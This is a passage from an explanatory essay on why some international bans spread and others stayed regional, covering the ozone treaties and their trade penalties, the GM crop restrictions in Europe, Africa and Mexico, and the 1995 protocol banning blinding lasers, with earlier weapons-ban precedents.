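Suppose that there are 101 countries, that joining costs each of them 3 more than it gains from its own cuts (c − b = 3), and that a complete trade boycott would cost it 10. With 20 members, a country that stays out loses 10 × 20/100 = 2 in trade. Joining would cost it 3, so it stays out. With 50 members it would lose 5, so it joins. The tipping point is

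k* = (N−1)(c−b)/t = 100 × 3/10 = 30

Below 30 members, no country wants to join and existing members want to leave. Above 30, every country wants to join, and each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest. A treaty with no members and a treaty with all 101 are both stable, and the formula doesn't guarantee that countries will reach full membership, the better outcome. A clause that delays entry into force until membership passes 30 can get them there, because no country has to bear the cost of belonging to a treaty with only ten members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, interpret the protocol's entry-into-force condition this way.

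By the same formula, if the Multilateral Fund pays 2 of the 3, the tipping point falls from 30 members to 10. Cheaper substitutes have the same effect because they lower c. If b is larger than c, as the EPA believed it was for the United States, a country joins even without a penalty. If a boycott would cost a country only 2, the tipping point rises to 150 members, more than the number of countries in the example, so the threat is useless.

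A country that joins must stop trading with those still outside, and the formula omits this important loss. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a later model of Barrett's, includes it. If all trade has the same value, adding the loss to the example changes the condition to b − c + t·(2k/(N−1) − 1) > 0.

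| Other countries already in | Gain from joining, simple formula | Gain from joining, counting lost trade with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −13 |
| 30 | 0 | −7 |
| 50 | +2 | −3 |
| 65 | +3.5 | 0 |
| 100 | +7 | +7 |

The tipping point rises from 30 countries to 65. A trade penalty can therefore make it harder to get the first countries to join and easier to get the last ones, so it helps to start with the largest traders. For CFCs, the loss from giving up trade with outsiders was probably small, because the ban covered a narrow range of goods and nearly all the big producers were in the treaty from the start.

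The formula also assumes that members will carry out the threat. Sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, and governments often decide they aren't worth imposing. Barrett thinks the threat was believable for CFCs because of leakage, the shift of production to countries outside the treaty. A member that let in cheap CFCs from outside would harm its own producers and undo its own cuts, so it had a reason to close its market even if it didn't want to punish anyone.

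Retaliation is also missing. Barrett and Dannenberg show that when outsiders can respond with tariffs of their own, the game is more likely to revert to a prisoner's dilemma. They also ran a laboratory experiment in which groups chose whether to link trade to a shared good. Groups that needed a majority to impose the link tried it less often than groups in which any one player could impose it, but they brought everyone in more often and ended up better off overall. The Montreal Protocol resembles the majority version because states adopted its trade measures by treaty.

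### Did the trade measures do the work?

Barrett emphasises that no party ever had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat of them was enough. But the restrictions would also have gone unused if countries had joined for other reasons. Russia's case is more direct evidence that the threat worked. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would not comply, other parties signalled that they might restrict its trade, and Barrett credits this with bringing Russia back into line. Because Russia had already joined, its case supports the claim that trade pressure helped keep members to the rules, but is weaker evidence of why they joined.

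There is some statistical evidence that the trade restriction increased membership. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, which found that early ratifications caused later ones because of the restriction. That effect is hard to isolate, as in any diffusion study, and it is harder here because substitutes became cheaper and more familiar as membership grew, which would also have produced a rush to join. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the protocol's amendments. This fits the idea that open economies have more to lose from exclusion, though governments that sign trade agreements may simply be more willing to sign treaties in general.

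Many countries cut their CFC emissions before the protocol took effect, and by more than it required. Young (2011) notes that some observers take this as evidence that the reductions were voluntary. Sunstein thinks it suggests the cuts served those countries' own interests. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several features that made the problem easier to solve than it looks: a harm people could understand, scientific agreement on its cause, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Barrett gives the treaty's design more credit than Sunstein does, but agrees that the starting conditions were unusually favourable.

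The substitutes that made the ban possible cost several times as much as CFCs, and DuPont had shelved its research on them because no customer would pay the higher price. The economy as a whole could afford them because each refrigerator needed so little, but they could not win a market without a rule against CFCs. American producers wanted that rule to bind their competitors too, and the trade measures gave them some assurance that it would.

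The formula suggests that different countries probably joined for different reasons. The United States, and other rich countries with a similar balance of costs and benefits, needed no penalty to join. For them, the treaty mainly protected their industries from competitors outside it. Countries that imported CFCs and had little industry of their own had two reasons to join, the shrinking market outside the treaty and the grace period. The two effects cannot be separated using the treaty's record. China and India joined only after the rich countries had promised to pay. Barrett adds that the payments helped make the threat of trade sanctions fair. Some countries may damage the environment but gain nothing from protecting it, and sanctions alone would push them to make cuts anyway.

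### Why the Kyoto Protocol fared worse

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average between 2008 and 2012. More than 130 states had ratified it by 2007, but most had no cuts to make, and the United States rejected it. Sunstein attributes the difference between Kyoto and the ozone treaty mainly to American calculations of costs and benefits. Influential studies suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than the country would gain, even if every party complied. American companies, which had come to support the ozone treaty, opposed Kyoto. European governments had mostly been cautious about controlling CFCs but were keener on climate commitments, several of which their economies could meet anyway.

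Magraw (2011), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, replies that Sunstein understates how different the two problems are and puts too much faith in cost-benefit analysis. Because fossil fuels are used throughout the economy, a government's decision about Kyoto differed from its decision about CFCs in more than scale.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, puts more weight on how negotiators wrote the two treaties. Montreal's cuts are permanent, and developing countries must eventually reach the same end point as rich ones, whereas Kyoto's cuts lasted five years and left developing countries without limits. A country that missed its Kyoto target had to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. But each country had to agree to its next target, so it could cancel the penalty by holding out for a generous one. Canada had promised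 to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 it was about 30 per cent above that target and suffered no meaningful sanction.

Barrett does not think that a trade ban like Montreal's would have saved Kyoto. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but the carbon released in making it depends on where the factory got its electricity, so two identical refrigerators from the same country may have different emissions. Banning all trade with non-members would be simpler, but so severe that countries might not do it, or might start a trade war if they did. Sunstein and Barrett therefore agree more than their emphases suggest, because CFCs had few uses and available replacements, which kept the cost of the ban manageable and made it practical to enforce.

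The 2015 Paris Agreement, like Kyoto before it, has no trade penalty. The United States' withdrawal from the agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*.

### The Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), CFC replacements that do not deplete ozone but trap a great deal of heat. By 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. The parties agreed on the amendment that October, after seven years of talks. It phases HFCs down but does not ban them completely. Industrialised countries began in 2019 and must cut by 85 per cent from their baseline by 2036. Most developing countries started in 2024 and must cut by 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group, which includes India, Pakistan and the Gulf states, starts in 2028 and must cut by 85 per cent by 2047.

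The Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications and entered into force on 1 January 2019. allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026) counts 176 of the protocol's 198 parties as members in November 2026. Five of the 22 parties that have not joined are African: Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan. Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a tenth-anniversary briefing note, reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

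Like the original treaty, the amendment restricts trade with non-members. Its ban on trading HFCs with them does not take effect until 2033. The ban also required 70 ratifications, a threshold the amendment passed long ago. Nearly nine in ten parties have already joined, years before the penalty applies. Governments may well consider the 2033 rule when planning their industries, and the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, an article by Barrett and others, credits the trade measure with making ratification in every country's interest. But substitutes for many uses, an institution that governments already trusted, and money could explain the high ratification rate at least as well.

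Funding is now tighter. The Multilateral Fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007, and it has since taken on the cost of the HFC phase-down. allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* (2026) reports that the protocol's expert panel estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, made up of $360 million in new money and unspent funds from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but it is only 41% to 57% of the panel's estimate. If payments brought developing countries in, the strain should show first in missed targets. The 22 countries that have not ratified the Kigali Amendment should do so as 2033 approaches if the trade rule matters as much as Barrett believes.

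## Disputed harm and powerful exporters: why bans on genetically modified crops stayed regional

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted for a useful trait, most often resistance to insects or tolerance of a weedkiller. American farmers began growing them in 1994, and Canada, Argentina and Australia followed within two years. The first large shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe in 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef. Many Europeans had just lost faith in official assurances about food and did not want the new crops. Rich governments and public opinion supported the bans that followed, as they had the CFC ban, but the main growing countries never joined.

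### The European halt on approvals

A company that wants to sell or grow a GM crop in the European Union needs the EU's approval, and member governments vote on each application. Approvals stopped after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing, and together they had enough votes to do so. Some governments also banned particular varieties that the EU had already approved.

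The new rules, introduced in 2003, require food makers to label any ingredient that is more than 0.9 per cent GM, but exempt meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a sweetcorn for import. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). They relied mainly on the WTO's agreement on sanitary measures, which lets a country restrict food and plants to protect health, but requires it to assess the risk scientifically and forbids undue delay in approving products.

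The US Trade Representative's case history, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, records that the European side categorically denied that a moratorium existed. In September 2006 the WTO panel found that one had been in force from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel.

The panel's ruling was narrow and did not address whether GM crops are safe. According to *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a one-page summary of the dispute, the panel treated the moratorium as a procedural decision to postpone approvals, so it did not ask whether science justified the halt. It ruled against the delay, both in general and in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

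The nine national bans, in Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, fared worse, because the panel found that none rested on a proper risk assessment. Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, a commentary from a group that campaigns for the crops, points out that the EU's own scientific committees had reviewed these countries' evidence and still considered the risk acceptable. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, call the dispute a harder test of the WTO's procedures than any before it, partly because food raises ethical questions. Many Europeans objected to corporate control of seed or to industrial farming, and the sanitary agreement makes no allowance for such objections.

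Losing the case had few consequences for the EU. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions, but a month later the two sides asked the arbitrators to suspend their work, and USTR still lists the case as pending. Canada and Argentina settled in 2009 and 2010 in return for regular talks.

### The opt-out and the law on new genomic techniques

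Approvals for import continued after 2004, but governments remained deadlocked over planting. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 member states opposed an insect-resistant maize and five supported it, but the 19 did not have enough weighted votes to reject it. A 2015 directive lets a member state ask a company to exclude its territory from an approval. If the company refuses, the state can ban the crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social effects, provided that these do not contradict the EU's safety assessment. A government can therefore now refuse a crop without claiming that it is dangerous.

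In 2015, seventeen EU states opted out of GM crop cultivation across their whole territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom did so for some regions. Monsanto, which made the only GM crop then grown in the EU, an insect-resistant maize, accepted the exclusions. Only Spain and Portugal still plant it. Several other members have no formal ban but grow no GM crops.

The newest EU law narrows what counts as a GM crop. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants altered by newer methods, such as gene editing, fall under the GM rules. The European Commission proposed a change in 2023. The resulting regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from July 2028. European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes the regulation's two categories. Category 1 plants have a few changes that conventional breeding could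 also have produced. They are exempt from the GM rules, but their seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use them. Category 2 plants remain under the GM rules, and member states can still prohibit growing them.

A plant cannot enter category 1 if its new trait is tolerance of a weedkiller or production of a known insecticide. These are the most common engineered traits in American crops, so the law relaxes the rules for edited plants without resolving the older dispute over genetically modified crops.

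### What the Cartagena Protocol requires

The treaty closest to a global rule on GM crops is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in January 2000 and in force since September 2003. It regulates trade in "living modified organisms", which include seeds and whole grain but not flour or oil, and does not ban any of them. It sets one procedure for seed and a lighter one for food (Centre for International Law, *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*, 2000).

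Before a GM seed first crosses a border for planting, the exporting side must notify the importing country in writing. That country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to approve the seed, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. A failure to reply does not count as consent. The importing country must base its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for.

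Grain meant for food, animal feed or processing does not need this prior consent. A country that approves a GM crop for its own market must tell the other parties within 15 days, and each can then decide under its own law whether to import it. Exporters need only state in the shipping documents that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms. Most of the trade falls under these lighter rules, because far more GM grain than GM seed crosses borders.

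The protocol's most disputed provision lets a country act to avoid possible harm without scientific certainty that the harm would occur. LegaCarta's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity* reads this as permission to ban GM imports without any scientific evidence of harm. That slightly overstates the provision's effect for seed, because the importer must still assess the risk. A country may be stricter than the protocol only where its other international obligations allow, and the preamble says the protocol neither changes existing obligations nor is subordinate to them. In the 2006 case, the WTO panel declined to apply the protocol because some WTO members had not joined it.

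The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) shows 173 parties in July 2026. According to Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*, these include Brazil, China, India and Mexico, but not the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile or Russia. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Cartagena Protocol lets parties keep trading with non-parties as long as the trade is consistent with its objective. Membership is also weak evidence of support for a ban, since Brazil is a party and the world's second-largest grower of genetically modified crops.

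### Copies and reversals

Restrictions modelled on European rules spread most visibly in Africa. During the southern African food crisis of 2002, Zambia refused American maize that might be genetically modified. Its government cited health, but also feared that farmers would plant some of the grain and that European buyers would then reject Zambian produce. Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted such maize only if it arrived milled, so that it could not be planted. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, records that the United States told the WTO panel that Europe's moratorium had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict trade and hold back research. The United States was arguing its own case, and a government's stated worry about exports does not show how much that worry influenced its decision.

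Governments relaxed many of these restrictions when food ran short. Zimbabwe began to allow GM maize imports in 2020, during a drought. Kenya's cabinet had banned GM imports in November 2012, weeks after a French team reported tumours in rats fed GM maize. The journal that published the study retracted it a year later because the team had used too few rats, of a strain prone to tumours. But the ban lasted until October 2022, when Kenya was in its worst drought for about forty years. Opponents sued, and judges suspended the new policy more than once while the cases were pending.

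allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Kenya's biosafety authority was telling border officials to check that it had cleared every GM import. Kenya was therefore licensing these imports rather than banning them. Ghana has begun to grow an insect-resistant cowpea, and several African countries are introducing GM maize.

Mexico restricted GM maize for different reasons. Farmers first domesticated maize there, Mexicans eat it daily as tortillas, and many fear that GM pollen will alter the native varieties. A decree of February 2023 prohibited GM maize in tortillas and dough and told officials to replace it gradually in other food and in animal feed. The United States, which sells more maize to Mexico than to any other country, challenged the decree under the North American trade agreement. On 20 December 2024 a panel upheld all seven American claims, chiefly because Mexico had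 not based the measures on a proper risk assessment.

Mexico withdrew the measures within about seven weeks. In March 2025 it amended its constitution to ban the planting of GM maize, a question the panel had not considered. More than 80 per cent of Mexican exports go to the United States, so Mexico had far more to lose from retaliation than the EU had in 2008. Trade law did not stop Mexico or the EU from refusing to grow the crops.

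### Who grows them and who refuses

Farmers planted a record 216.0 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*, which reports figures from a market research firm that tracks 30 countries. Brazil planted 70 million hectares, and China's area rose by 79 per cent as the country expanded GM maize and soybeans. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes the technology, reports in *Global Status of Commercialized Biotech/GM Crops* (2026) that 44 countries have grown GM crops since 1996, 31 of them in 2024, and that another 29 have only imported them.

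Four countries had 85 per cent of the world's area of genetically modified crops in 2024. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* gives 75.4 million hectares for the United States, 67.9 million for Brazil, 23.8 million for Argentina and 11.7 million for Canada, and AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) gives a world total of 209.8 million. The United States, Argentina and Canada, which are not parties to the Cartagena Protocol, had 53 per cent of that total.

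*Global GMO acreage remains stagnant*, from Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of genetically modified crops, reports that they cover only 4.2 per cent of the world's farmland, including pasture. Their share of cropland is about 13 per cent.

The countries opposed to GM crops are harder to count, because many countries have neither approved nor banned one. Besides the 17 EU states, Switzerland, Russia and Peru prohibit planting by law or moratorium. Europe, including countries outside the EU, had roughly 660,000 hectares of GM crops in 2024, or 0.3 per cent of the world total.

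Governments also decide separately whether to allow a genetically modified crop to be grown and whether to allow it to be imported. De Grazia, Rada and Graff, in *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology*, found that 74 per cent of the approvals governments issued between 1992 and 2024 were for import and only 26 per cent for growing. The EU is a large part of that pattern. It imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, most of it genetically modified, to feed its livestock.

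### Why the bans did not become global

Governments never agreed that genetically modified (GM) crops were harmful. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed about twenty years of research and found no sign that eating GM crops was riskier than eating conventional ones, though it called the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds a major problem for farmers. Governments that wanted to persuade others to ban the crops had no finding comparable to the ozone hole.

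The growers also had a lot to lose from a ban. De Grazia and colleagues cite a review of 147 studies which found that, on average, GM crops raised yields by about a fifth and farm profits by more than two-thirds, while reducing pesticide use by 37 per cent. One estimate in *GM Crops and Trade Policies* (Han, 2026) is that GM crops had added a total of $261.3 billion to farm income by 2020. The gains depend on how bad the local pests and weeds are, and much of northern Europe grows wheat, for which there was no GM variety on the market. A ban on planting therefore cost Europe little, but would have been expensive for Brazil or the United States.

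Brazil shows how hard it is to maintain a ban on GM crops where farmers want to grow them. Its courts kept GM soybeans off the legal market from 1998, but growers in the south planted seed smuggled from Argentina, and in 2003 the government let them sell the harvest.

Europe did not need other countries to join its bans. CFCs released in one country thinned the ozone layer over every other country, whereas GM maize grown in Iowa does not affect fields in Austria. Some GM material does cross borders, through drifting pollen or grain mixed during shipping. When traces of an unapproved American rice turned up in European shops in 2006, the EU required tests on rice shipments. It could deal with the problem at its own ports without asking the United States to stop growing anything. European governments therefore had little reason to push for a worldwide ban, and exporters had no reason to accept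 one.

Trade rules had favoured the CFC ban but worked against bans on genetically modified crops, because they put the burden of proof on the country that refused a product. Their effect was uneven, since the EU could ignore an adverse ruling and Mexico could not. The rules explain the scarcity of import bans better than that of planting bans, which exporters have rarely challenged.

### Did the bans follow Europe's market power?

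A rival explanation is that countries restricted GM crops only if they depended on European customers. Southern Africa in 2002 fits this explanation well, as does the recent African turn towards GM crops such as cowpea, which farmers grow mainly for local markets.

Europe's leverage as a buyer does not explain policy in Brazil and Argentina, which are among its main suppliers of soybeans but became two of the three largest growers of GM crops. Restrictions also appeared where Europe had little leverage. Russia banned planting in 2016, when its relations with the EU were poor, and Mexico and Peru restricted GM crops more out of concern for native plants than because of European buyers.

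Europe's market power had limited effect partly because the EU kept buying GM feed and did not require labels on meat and milk from animals that ate it. Soybean exporters therefore had no reason to stop planting GM seed and only had to avoid varieties the EU had not yet approved. The EU could have refused GM feed, but that would have been very expensive for its livestock farmers, and it would have had to defend the refusal at the WTO despite its own scientists' findings.

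## Low military value and a narrow rule: the ban on blinding lasers

Armies had much less to lose from a ban on blinding lasers than farmers in the Americas had from a worldwide ban on genetically modified crops, which governments there never accepted. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, but for most of the next two decades few governments took any interest. In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a ban by consensus as the convention's Protocol IV, and China, Russia and the United States all later joined it.

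### Sweden, the Red Cross and the expert meetings

By the 1980s armies used lasers mainly to measure the distance to a target or to mark it for a guided bomb. A strong enough beam can also blind a person, because the eye's lens focuses the light on the retina, and binoculars concentrate it further. According to a memo on the ban's history (Stop Killer Robots, 2014), Sweden raised the danger in the mid-1970s at meetings in Lucerne and Lugano held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

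*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), by an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations, gives the fullest account of how the ban came about. The laws of war forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries worse than it takes to put soldiers out of the fight. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal for this reason. A few states that wanted such weapons objected, while most of the others knew nothing about the research and thought laser weapons were science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

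The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to establish the facts. The first brought together specialists in lasers, eyes, psychology and law. The second covered the physics and medicine of laser injuries. At the third, experts compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule and thought a new CCW protocol was the most sensible way to make one.

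Many officials agreed that armies should protect civilians but found it hard to accept limits on how soldiers could injure one another. A blinding laser does not kill and can be aimed precisely, so it seemed milder than a rifle.

The ICRC also appealed to armies' own interests. It argued that blinding lasers would spread quickly because they would be light and cost about as much as an ordinary rifle. Experts at the 1991 meeting estimated that rich countries would have a lead of 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch's 2015 paper *Precedent for Preemption* argues that this reasoning helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. By contrast, European governments had no similar reason to care what American farmers planted.

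### How the ban passed in 1995

In 1993 France requested a conference to review the CCW, mainly to tighten its rules on landmines. After persistent pressure from Sweden, the states that called the conference also left room for a new protocol, though most worried that it would distract from landmines. At a preparatory meeting of government experts in January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser ban and only the United States opposed one. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) quotes the American delegate, Michael Matheson, as saying that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". The conference was likely to require consensus, so American opposition could have stopped the protocol.

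That spring two laser weapons came close to mass production. The Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia, with a leaflet advertising its power to "injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant". The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a laser mounted on a rifle. Its official purpose was to find and jam enemy optical devices, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign, because many ministries had assumed such weapons were far off.

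The United States dropped its opposition to a ban over the summer. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American blinding-laser programmes, several of which the public had not known about. In July, 51 members of Congress asked Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding. Arkin describes an intense and often emotional debate inside the Pentagon. Some officers already had doubts, and the American commander in Somalia had forbidden troops to dazzle people with experimental lasers. On 1 September, three weeks before the review conference, Perry announced that the United States would prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

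The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. China had not said whether it would support a protocol, but the next day its delegate announced that China was ready to negotiate. A committee chaired by the German ambassador had agreed on a text by 5 October. A week later the Pentagon announced that it had cancelled the rifle-mounted laser, soon after the Army had awarded the first contract in a programme expected to be worth $250 million. The conference adopted Protocol IV on 13 October, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998.

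The landmine talks, the main business of the Vienna conference, ended in deadlock. The same governments negotiated the laser protocol in the same weeks and under the same consensus rule, but they had millions of mines in their arsenals and almost no blinding lasers. A consensus rule does not by itself prevent a ban, and by October 1995 no state valued blinding lasers enough to veto the protocol.

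### What the protocol forbids and allows

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It also prohibits states from transferring such weapons to anyone. Delegations disagreed about the word "specifically". The American delegation thought it covered a weapon with other functions besides blinding, the French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC objected to basing a ban on an ambiguous word. The delegates therefore added that the rule applies whether blinding is a weapon's only combat function or one of several.

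Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four refused, arguing that a production ban would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. Austria won the ban on transfers by pointing out that a party could otherwise supply the weapon to a state outside the protocol that might use it.

Article 2 requires governments to take "all feasible precautions", including training their forces, to avoid permanently blinding people with lasers that are not designed to blind. An earlier draft would have prohibited using laser beams to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder could face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the conference should worry about the victims of blinding, not potential war criminals. The final wording, which a few delegations worked out on the evening of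 3 October, places the duty on the state and leaves out the general prohibition.

Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. Campaigners called the reference to optical equipment a loophole, since a beam aimed at a gunsight can blind the soldier looking through it. A laser can disable an electronic camera without reaching anyone's eyes, but it has no effect on ordinary binoculars and passes through to the user. Doswald-Beck therefore argues that blinding someone through binoculars is deliberate and that the exemption does not apply.

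Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 200. An eye specialist told delegates in Vienna that this scale measures blurring, like that caused by cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. Several delegations still insisted on a number so that states could tell whether someone had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed it.

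Dazzlers fall outside the protocol because they overwhelm a person's sight only temporarily. However, a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. The protocol probably does not apply in peacetime. Austria proposed that it should, but the delegates agreed only that it covered wars between states and civil wars. They also dropped an Austrian clause committing the parties to consult one another about compliance problems, because they ran out of time.

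Fifteen governments said in Vienna that they would have liked a stricter text. According to UNODA's summary of a 2022 seminar, Matheson said that limiting the protocol to serious, irreversible blinding of unenhanced vision had helped convince some reluctant states. One was the United States, which had agreed to negotiate on condition that it could still use lasers for targeting, range-finding and countering optical devices. Japan, the Czech Republic and the European Union also supported the ban on the understanding that it would not affect legitimate military lasers. A ban on blinding by any laser would have threatened equipment that modern armies used every day. Britain said that it would have had to restrict its use of lasers, making other weapons less accurate.

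### Compliance since 1995

Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that no state, inside or outside the protocol, had produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. The United States had cancelled its rifle laser, and Norinco appeared to have taken its product off the market. The claim holds up well for the years since 1995, but the ban may not have been entirely pre-emptive. A 1997 CIA document says that Iraqi lasers caused more than 4,000 eye injuries among Iranian soldiers in the 1980–88 war, and that Iraq used some of them specifically to injure people.

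The most serious allegation since 1995 comes from Ukraine. The Kyiv Post's 2018 article *Russia reportedly tests prohibited blinding laser weaponry in Donbas* reports that at least six Ukrainian servicemen had suffered eye injuries since 2016 in fighting with Russian-backed forces. In one incident, three border guards were watching enemy positions about a kilometre away. The guards using monoculars each suffered an injury to one eye, and the one using binoculars suffered injuries to both, which suggests a laser. Nobody identified the device. Treatment restored 80 to 100 per cent of the guards' sight, though their central vision had deteriorated.

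Even if Russian-backed forces did use a laser, they may not have broken the protocol, because the guards were looking through magnifying lenses and most of their sight returned. *Russia Reportedly Tests Prohibited Blinding Laser Weaponry in Donbas*, a note from the US defence information centre DSIAC, concludes that the protocol allows lasers that could injure people using such optics, a more permissive reading than Doswald-Beck's. DSIAC adds that range-finders may have injured some of the Iranian soldiers in the same way.

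Complaints about dazzling have been much more common, and many concern China. Shephard Media's *USN shines a light on laser incident in Pacific* describes an American protest after a Chinese destroyer aimed a laser at a patrol aircraft west of Guam in 2020. The US Navy cited a code for unplanned encounters at sea and a memorandum between the two defence ministries, both of which cover peacetime behaviour. Australia accused a Chinese warship of a similar act in 2022. Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023) reports an incident in the South China Sea that caused temporary blindness.

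*Germany says China laser targeted aircraft during EU mission* (Burke, 2025) reports that Germany summoned the Chinese ambassador in July 2025 over a laser aimed at a German aircraft above the Red Sea. China denied targeting the plane, according to *Red Sea laser row rumbles on* (The Star, 2025). In November a laser from the Russian spy ship *Yantar* struck a British patrol aircraft near Scotland. The armed forces minister told the House of Commons that doctors had examined the crew and found no injuries (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

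These incidents were dangerous, because a dazzled pilot can crash, but none is known to have blinded anyone permanently. They took place outside armed conflict between the states involved, and a dazzler does not meet the definition in Article 1. Western navies use dazzlers too. Laser Wars' *This Is What Laser Warfare Looks Like*, a 2026 newsletter article, reports that American sailors have used handheld ones to ward off Iranian boats. It also reports that France, Russia, South Korea, Indonesia and Belarus had developed or fielded handheld models in the previous year.

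### Explosive bullets and balloons

Earlier attempts to ban weapons in advance had mixed results. In the 1860s Russia developed bullets that exploded on impact, originally for use against ammunition wagons. By 1867 newer versions also exploded on contact with softer targets, including human bodies, and caused terrible wounds. Russia called a conference in St Petersburg, and in 1868 nineteen states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. In 2018 the president of the ICRC called this the first formal multilateral agreement to prohibit a weapon in war, and noted that Russia had given up a weapon it had invented. Russia may also have wanted to stop other armies from adopting it. At Britain's insistence, the rule applied only to wars among the signatories, which left Britain free to use the bullets in its empire.

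The 1868 ban held, and states later extended it. In the 1890s Britain began making expanding bullets at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, because the small wounds from its newer rifles rarely killed at once. The 1868 declaration did not strictly prohibit these bullets, which flattened inside the body without exploding, but critics in Parliament and abroad said they violated its spirit. Other states banned them at the Hague peace conference of 1899 over British objections. British commentators complained, with some reason, that rivals wanted to deprive Britain of a useful weapon. Britain nevertheless gave up a weapon it wanted and accepted the ban by 1907, largely out of concern for its reputation and under pressure from powers that had less use for the bullets.

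The same 1899 conference prohibited dropping projectiles from balloons, but only for five years. Balloons were inaccurate, and delegates expected more accurate airships to follow soon. By the second Hague conference in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewing the ban. Britain had refused the original declaration but now supported an extension, because aircraft threatened its naval advantage. The major powers did not renew the ban. In November 1911, an Italian pilot in Libya dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, and by the end of the First World War all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

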